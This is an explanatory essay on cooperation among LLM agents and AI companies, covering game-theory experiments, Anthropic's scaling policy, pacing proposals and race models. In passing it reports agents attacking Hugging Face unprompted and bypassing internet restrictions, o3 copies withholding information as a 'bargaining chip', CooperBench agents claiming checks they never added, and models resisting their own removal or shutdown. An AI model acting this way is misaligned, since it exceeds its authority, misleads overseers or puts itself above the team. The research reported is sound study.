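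*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the closest simulation to Ostrom's villages. Five agents shared the GovSim lake, but in this version each starved if it could not cover 7 tons a round from its catch or savings. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. They most often proposed catch limits, and about a third of those passed. With plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without a starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, though chance could explain this improvement given the number of comparisons Rehm made. The agents also had an easier task than the villagers of Törbel, because the software enforced every law and they did not have to monitor one another.

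Self-government did not help when Rehm shrank the lake until it could feed only four of the five agents, and only 1 group in 40 avoided starvation. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but proposals that named the agent to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time if they would remove another agent and 3% of the time if they would remove itself. Turning on extended reasoning raised the number of successful groups from 1 to 11, and all 11 removed an agent. Giving the group a reserve of 100 tons also produced 11 successes, but ten of those groups kept all five members.

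### Whether free riding is a mistake

A player who cares only about her own tokens is right to contribute nothing in a single round. So o1-mini reasoned well if it had that goal and its choices did not affect later rounds. Llama was wrong to argue that a full contribution would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", because in a group of seven it got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Llama also argued that its generosity might attract rewards, which was a better argument in a group whose members often gave them.

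Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose four players contribute everything until somebody holds back, and nothing from then on. Contributing earns 32 a round, while holding back earns 44 once and 20 in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, contributing is the better choice when

32 / (1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A selfish player who thinks the game more likely than not to continue should therefore contribute, provided that the others really follow this rule. If everybody knows which round is the last, the argument fails, because nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. The prompts printed by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the number of the current round but not of the last, so the models had no final round to reason back from. o1-mini's agents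 averaged slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have earned by doing nothing at all, and a more far-sighted selfish player would at least have tried to do better.

Even good reasoning and nearly identical interests don't guarantee a good result. The computer scientist Conitzer gives an example in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The lower choice sets the quality of the whole service, which is nearly all they care about, but the agent that chooses lower gets a small advantage. If both choose 100, each gets 111. If one drops to 90, it gets 112. The other then does better at 80, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and each get 11.

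This is a form of the traveler's dilemma, in which people usually claim close to the maximum when the advantage from undercutting is small. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85.2% of the time in that game when it answered directly and 8.0% when it reasoned first, although its instructions were to maximise its long-run payoff. Some capable models cooperated fully in the public goods game whether or not they reasoned first. Reasoning does most harm where each step of an argument looks sound but the conclusion leads to an outcome no player wants.

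Conitzer suggests that machines could escape such traps in ways that people cannot. Two programs that can read each other's code could each follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise defect". Neither program gains by changing its rule, because any change makes the other defect. The agents in these experiments could not inspect one another. Whether copies that share one goal do better is a separate question.

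### How much depends on the prompt

People's cooperation depends on wording too. In a 2004 study by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two thirds of players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game", and about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Some models are more sensitive than people, even to changes that carry no meaning. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points, and telling it to be self-interested cut it by about as much.

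These are the extreme cases. Across the games he tested, changing only the layout or order of the same information made a reliable difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told or how they were set up did so in 56 of 111. Teo found that a cooperative or competitive description had no effect on average, though the larger Qwen models gave less under the competitive one and the smaller ones gave more. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a public goods game in which contributions did decline, as people's do, and declined faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than in English. In Rehm's simulation, adding one sentence could move the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, and reminders of duty to the community raised it.

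Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama and o1-mini with different payoffs and a prompt written as a story, and the contrast between the two models largely remained. But their standard prompt already leaned towards competition. It specified no goal, gave each agent its cumulative payoff, and included the agent's rank in the record of past rounds. An agent trying to finish first has a reason to free ride even when contributing would earn it more, because a contribution also helps its rivals.

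We can't tell from the models' explanations which goal they had. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared what models wrote with what changed their choices, and found that the written reasoning sometimes left out the deciding factor. Some models also wrote that they suspected a test. It would be more informative to give o1-mini the same game three times, once telling it to maximise its own tokens, once telling it to maximise the group's total, and once giving it no goal. If it contributed everything when told to maximise the group's total and nothing in the other two games, it would be able to cooperate but would assume it was playing for itself unless told otherwise.

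## AI companies that say they would slow down together

Unlike players in a public goods experiment, the companies that build the most capable AI models have to estimate their own payoffs, and outsiders can only infer those payoffs from what the companies say and do. In 2026 the heads of several of them backed a call to slow development so that safety work could keep up. But the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested, according to Semafor, that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

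### From a pledge to a proposal

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

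Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier have good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. These terms resemble the behaviour of the conditional cooperators in the public goods game.

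A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the image economists use for commitment devices. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* objected that when Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to something alone, it means "will not". The objection is fair about pausing, which any company can do, but less fair about the strictest security measures, since Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls the highest security standard "currently not possible".

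In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It did not ask anyone to slow down now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he wouldn't use the word "deceleration" but that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

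On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

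On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help verify that companies are keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development, but they don't set one, and the accord is voluntary.

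*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training on text) from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

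### Which game the companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on how much each company fears a disaster, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If only one slows, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. If both race, each gains an extra 10 because the benefits of AI arrive sooner. The probability that racing causes a disaster is 15% if one company races and 20% if both do. Each company loses L in a disaster, whoever causes it. The table gives one company's average payoff for four values of L.

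| L | Both slow | Only the rival slows | Neither slows | Only this company slows | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 77 | 56 | 17 | No coordination failure |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 50 | 20 | −20 | −40 | Stag hunt |
| 1,000 | 50 | −70 | −140 | −130 | Each slows anyway |

When L is 20, both companies are better off racing than slowing together, so racing is not a failure from their point of view. When L is 100, both would gain from slowing together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. When L is 400, each company wants to slow if its rival slows and race if its rival races. It should slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow is at least 40%.

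A company in the prisoner's dilemma and a company in the stag hunt could both honestly say that they want everyone to slow down, but only the one in the stag hunt would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same. Altman's and Musk's replies therefore don't show which game their companies are in. If L is 400 for one company and 100 for the other, the company with the lower L races, and the other, expecting this, races too. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures fits a stag hunt, but Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about those competitors is strong enough.

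Trust is also harder to establish with more rivals. If one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, every rival has to slow. If each has an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that they all do is 41% with four rivals and 33% with five.

Some companies may also be further ahead than others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The column puts Amodei's proposal in this category, with China as the laggard, because he wants to slow American companies while restricting China's access to chips. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and restricting its chip supply does not increase that fear.

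### Those who want a different outcome

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every company has enough reason of its own to hold back an unsafe model, companies don't need to coordinate. This argument is reasonable for faults that would mostly hurt a company's own customers and reputation, but weaker where the harm falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

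*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Trump rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage. He also called the premise a "sick conspiracy", but his argument about China doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. In the example, a company for which L is 400 should still race if it is sure that its rival won't slow, because it would get −20 by racing and −40 by slowing alone. China's response gave little sign that it would slow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump's argument is weaker against a slowdown short enough to leave the United States ahead.

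Others think slowing down is not nearly enough, because a slower race could still produce AI that people can't control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban such AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A slowdown could also benefit the companies at other people's expense. A cartel solves a coordination problem for its members, and its customers pay higher prices as a result. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would keep out new competitors that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves everyone's position.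 This gives the rivals a reason to doubt the proposal, though it doesn't make the danger any less real.

### Why a close race is more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

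If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each team chooses

s = μ / (ne)

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows all the capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

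s = Δ / e

The leader chooses this level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, partly because the top two are then usually closer in capability. Letting teams know each other's capabilities is dangerous for a similar reason. If two teams know they are almost level, each can win by cutting safety slightly below the other's, so the leader can take hardly any precautions without losing. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from the same cut.

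AI companies know a good deal about one another's capabilities, since public rankings compare their released systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, the danger is greatest when leads are small and well known. But the model covers a single race with one winner, and its teams can't make agreements. Real companies release one system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time, so the race model is better for showing which conditions raise the danger than for estimating its size.

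### Companies that paused alone

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused training again in September after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused some of its training.

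A company may have private reasons to pause, even though each of these pauses would have been a mistake in a pure prisoner's dilemma. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and its maker could be liable for any damage it causes. A company that stops to repair its own product isn't necessarily giving anything up for the common good, any more than a carmaker is when it recalls cars with faulty brakes.

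A company with a lead can also use some of it for safety. The leader does this in the race model, and in its February policy Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead or its competitors are also careful. So unilateral pauses are evidence against the idea that every company always goes as fast as it can, but they are compatible with a race. If a company paused while it was behind, and for longer than its own repairs needed, that would be much stronger evidence that it was willing to give something up.

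Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to explain away. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it would use up half of a three-month lead. At least one large rival kept releasing models: according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The same article reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. But it continued small-scale research and development. Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining further if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If that work is unfinished in January and a rival has taken the lead, Anthropic's response would show more about its payoffs than the first six weeks did.

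### What inspectors and penalties would change

In a stag hunt, inspectors may be enough to get companies to slow down, because a company that can see its rivals slowing has no reason to race. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six researchers from METR, which tests AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

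Rivals have to believe the inspectors, though. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A competitor might reasonably wonder whether Accenture would be strict with such a client. The race model also suggests that evaluators should report whether a company is keeping to the rules, but not how capable its unreleased model is, because rivals would then know exactly how close the race was.

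A slowdown is much harder to check from outside than the size of a herd in Törbel, where the villagers could count the cows. The New Indian Express compares it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company could check a waiting period, which has start and end dates, more easily than a rate of progress. But Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, so somebody still has to judge whether an experiment is safety research.

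In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if companies caught racing are penalized. In the example's row where L is 100, a company gains 15 by racing if its rival slows and 35 if its rival races too. A guaranteed penalty of more than 35 would therefore make slowing the better choice in both cases. Once both companies had slowed, a guaranteed penalty of more than 15 would be enough to keep them from racing, but if inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 30. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and this could hurt a company in a close race more than a fine would.

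Government may have to be involved even if the companies trust one another. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and The New Indian Express reports that his plan includes an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can agree to limit the rate of progress. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it. An American law also couldn't penalise a company in China, so it would change the incentives Anthropic and OpenAI face in competing with each other but wouldn't address Trump's objection.

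## Teams made of copies of one model

A developer can give every copy of a model the same goal, whereas rival companies have different goals. Sotala predicted that such copies would cooperate perfectly, but people often cooperate badly even when they want the same thing.

### How human teams fall short

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read everything about the candidates, more than 80% of groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be the best. In other groups, each member had read about only some of the best candidate's strengths. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose him.

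Psychologists call this a hidden profile. One cause is that facts everybody knows are more likely to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one person.

People also tend to produce less per person when they work in groups. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913 that when eight men pulled together, each pulled about half as hard as a man pulling alone. They might have been trying less hard, or pulling at slightly different moments. In 1979 Bibb Latané and two colleagues separated these causes by asking students wearing blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced about 74% of the sound they made alone. In real groups of six, each person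 produced about 36%. So people did try less hard, but much of the loss came from how their efforts combined.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. If every pair needed an hour a week, each member of the team of five would spend 4 hours talking, and each member of the team of fifty would spend 49, more than a working week. But not every pair has to talk. If one of the fifty coordinates the rest, 49 links are enough.

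### Ten copies and free help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested copies of a model in a game where a copy loses nothing by helping another. Ten copies work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each copy starts with a different set. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces, which other copies may hold. A directory lists which copy has each piece. On its turn, a copy can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. A copy keeps any piece it sends.

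Each finished task earns $10,000 for the copy that submits it, but the prompt tells every copy to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A copy earns nothing extra by refusing to help, so this is not a social dilemma. A purely selfish copy would be indifferent about sending a piece, while one that followed its instructions would always send it.

To find out how well a team could do, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it can. Each task takes one round to request pieces and one to submit, so ten copies working on two tasks at a time should finish 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread during the game, so later tasks needed fewer requests.

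The researchers then tried to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, software made all the requests, so the copies did not have to work out what to ask for. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so no copy could withhold anything. The table gives the number of tasks finished as a share of the program's 204.

| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
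|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Copies of o3 did nearly everything right when software handled the job of answering requests, so they could work out what to request and when to submit. But they did badly when they had to answer each other's requests. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually helped when they received a request but were poor at making requests.

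The private notes each copy wrote before acting also suggest that o3 was unwilling to share. 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, bargaining power or putting its own tasks first, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". A search for the same kinds of phrases found none in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling too. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and in the normal game its copies answered 95% of requests. o3-mini also did much worse when software made the requests for it, although this should have made the game easier. In that version its copies submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already had every piece, and withheld information can't explain that. Perhaps the stream of automatic requests distracted them from their own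 tasks. The test therefore doesn't separate unwillingness from incompetence as cleanly as the researchers claim.

They also found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and how well its copies performed together (r = 0.16). A sample of eight models is too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

### What got them to share

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added rules to the prompt telling each copy to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit as soon as it could. The second paid a copy $1,000 for each piece it sent. The third hid the other copies' earnings, public system messages, and the copy's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks finished.

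| Model | No change | Explicit rules | Payment for sending | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |

The payment nearly tripled o3's output. A copy that had fully adopted the team's goal would not have needed the payment, because sending a piece already helped the team to earn $10,000. This suggests that o3's copies were at least partly acting in their own interest. Even with the payment, they finished only about half as many tasks as the simple program.

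GPT-5-mini gained most from the explicit rules, which the researchers intended as a remedy for incompetence. But one rule was to send what others ask for, so the rules could also have helped a model that was capable but unwilling. Hiding information helped most models, and the researchers suggest that it made the game seem less competitive. Because they removed several things at once, the improvement could have another cause, such as a shorter prompt.

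None of this refutes Sotala's prediction, which is about copies that actually share one goal. Ten copies of o3 did not pursue a common goal even when told to. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test because its copies almost always helped when asked, but they still finished a fifth fewer tasks than the program in the normal game.

### Two agents on one program

Real work also requires agents to fit their contributions together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Two agents running the same model each add a different feature to the same program. They work on separate copies of the code and can't see each other's changes, but they can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and tests both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

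Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. Across the five models tested, working in pairs lowered the success rate by 30% on average. The researchers had written code that combined the features and passed all the tests, so the features were compatible.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messages reduced conflicts where both agents edited the same lines, especially if an agent sent a plan in its first turn. Such conflicts occurred in 29% of runs that began with a plan and 51% of those that didn't. But pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged without conflict, but the program failed.

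The researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it. For example, one agent went ahead as if its partner's code would not exist, although the partner had said exactly where that code would go.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check to the program, but the check was missing from the merged code.
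- In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Fifty runs are enough to show that all three problems are common, but not to rank them reliably. In the largest category, the agents received the important facts but failed to use them, unlike Stasser and Titus's hidden-profile groups, where such facts often never came up.

Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, where they say extra members usually improve productivity. But their main results include no human pairs, so they didn't measure this contrast. Brooks would have doubted that extra members usually help. Two human programmers who could only exchange messages, not see each other's code, might also do worse than one programmer with time to write both features.

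### When more agents help

In a smaller CooperBench trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would occur without any coordination problem if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. For example, if each feature independently had an 83% chance of working, all of them would work 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual success rates for three and four agents were well below these figures, so larger teams probably did have more trouble coordinating.

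Yadav and colleagues also ran their game with 20 copies. At that size, the program finished about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of this maximum fell from 79% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%. Twenty copies of DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than ten copies did.

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving every arrangement the same computing budget. In financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can do separately, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A team uses part of its budget on messages, and each member sees only part of what the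 others have learned.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. There was less room to improve, but the team still had to coordinate. Mistakes spread most in teams whose members worked independently, while a coordinator who checked the members' work caught many mistakes. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so these patterns are more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting its exact score.

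Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, applied Brooks's idea directly. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications using a Kimi K2 model, and counted the tokens used. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications, so it does not show which team size is best.

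### Good at matching, bad at differing

Copies of one model should have an advantage in predicting each other. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Some participants could give any answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from their partner. Partners could not communicate. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

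| Partners | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at matching, but they failed to differ about seven times as often. Both results follow from their similarity. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two copies agree with probability

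p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a model must name a letter that its copy won't choose. It avoids the obvious letters and picks Q half the time, X 30% of the time and Z 20% of the time. Two copies then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%, because both use the same method to pick an unusual letter. If they picked all 26 letters equally often, they would agree only about 4% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would match its copy every time.

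The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy for differing, which was to choose something obscure. Making their answers more random helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Even at extreme randomness settings, the models were still worse than people at differing and better at matching. They also did better when told to list many answers and then choose one at random.

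In a stag hunt like Ruth and Daniel's scheduling problem, both players need to make the same choice, so copies should do well if both favor the better system. But to divide up work, they need to make different choices. If two copies both start with the most important file, they will duplicate each other's work, and if both then switch to the second most important file to avoid this, they will do so again. A developer can solve this simple version by numbering the copies and telling each to take the file with its own number, but when a problem comes up that nobody foresaw, the copies have to work out a division themselves.

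### Thirty copies that think alike

Similarity also limits how much copies can learn from one another. People often ask several advisers the same question because the advisers' mistakes may cancel out. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers can't remove an error they all share.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard statistical formula to convert a team of N similar agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

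effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers.

| Correlation | 5 copies | 30 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Correlation can also change with team size. One formula for this is ρ = cN^(−γ), where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of copies, and c and γ are estimated from experiments. If γ is 0, the correlation is the same in a team of any size, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing as copies are added, but more and more slowly. Estimates of c and γ from teams of up to five copies predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family.

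In the main experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered questions alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and γ was 0, so 30 debating copies had an effective size of about 1.2. On maths problems, the effective size with debate was about 1.8. When each copy reread only its own earlier answer instead, 30 copies had an effective size of about 6.

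This extra variety did not make the team much more accurate, and much of it consisted of different wrong answers. On the maths problems, the accuracy of the team's most common answer rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% after revision, whether the copies had debated or only reread their own work. The improvement therefore came mostly from having each copy revise its answer, rather than from debate.

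Debate made the copies agree more, and Bertalanič and Fortuna have a simple model of how quickly. If each colleague's answer that a copy reads removes a fraction a of the remaining disagreement, then after reading k colleagues in each of t rounds, the share of disagreement left is

(1 − a)^(kt)

If a is 10%, reading two other copies' answers for three rounds leaves 0.9⁶, or 53%, and so does reading one other copy's answers for six rounds. In the experiments, teams with the same value of kt reached similar levels of agreement, though less reliably when they had only one round. Fewer rounds of debate therefore won't preserve variety if each copy reads more answers per round.

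Mixing models helped more. Teams split equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a c of 0.54 on the multiple-choice questions, which raised the limit from 1.2 to 1.9. That is still very small for a team of 30. These results come mostly from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Copies that all know the right answer will also agree, so a small effective size is not always a fault. One reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right on its own, and five debating copies of it had an effective size of 1.02. The extra copies wasted money there but did no harm. Agreement is more dangerous on questions the model gets wrong, because a user may take thirty identical answers as strong confirmation.

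### How newer models treat their copies

The models in Yadav's game and CooperBench date from 2025. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulation with more at stake for each copy. A model had to earn credits to pay for its computing, and the software would shut it down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another model.

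GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a copy of itself as much as its own. It did the same for a different model that it was told had similar goals. Sol would often accept being shut down if this gave 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called the other model a "fork", even though both words described a duplicate with the same history. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other model as much as its own, whether or not the other was a copy.

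In another version, the prompt described the simulation as a test that would run many times, with a model's average credits as its score. This gives copies a good reason to cooperate, because if every copy gave up 1 credit whenever that gave another copy 10, each would gain 9 on average. Fable favoured its own copies in this version, but Sol and GLM mostly took more for themselves. The researchers warn that small changes in the situation can greatly change how these models behave, so the results may not apply in other settings.

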